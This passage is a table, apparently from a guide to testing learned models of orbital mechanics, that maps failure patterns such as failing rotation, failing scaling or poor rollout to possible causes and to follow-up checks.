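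| Accurate on all bound orbits, wrong on escaping ones | ellipse fitting; a force that goes wrong far from the star | a sudden push at familiar distances |
| Fails rotation | patterns tied to particular coordinates; rounding errors in a chaotic system | the same test with a much shorter rollout |
| Passes rotation, fails scaling | a wrong force that depends only on distance; errors that accumulate over eight times as many steps | scaling within the training range, and ordinary orbits run for as many steps |
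| Fails after a push, but recovers without the older positions | ellipse fitting; disruption by an unfamiliar history | more positions after the push |
| Accurate when given the true velocity, wrong from positions alone | poor inference of the state; noise that hides the velocity | more precise positions |
| Accurate single steps, poor rollout | errors that the model amplifies; chaos in the true system | two runs of the true law from slightly different starts |
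| Training runs agree inside the ranges and disagree outside | several laws that fit the data; unstable training | training data from part of the outer range |
| Passes every test | the true law; a heuristic that matches it under all the conditions tested | larger changes, in new combinations |
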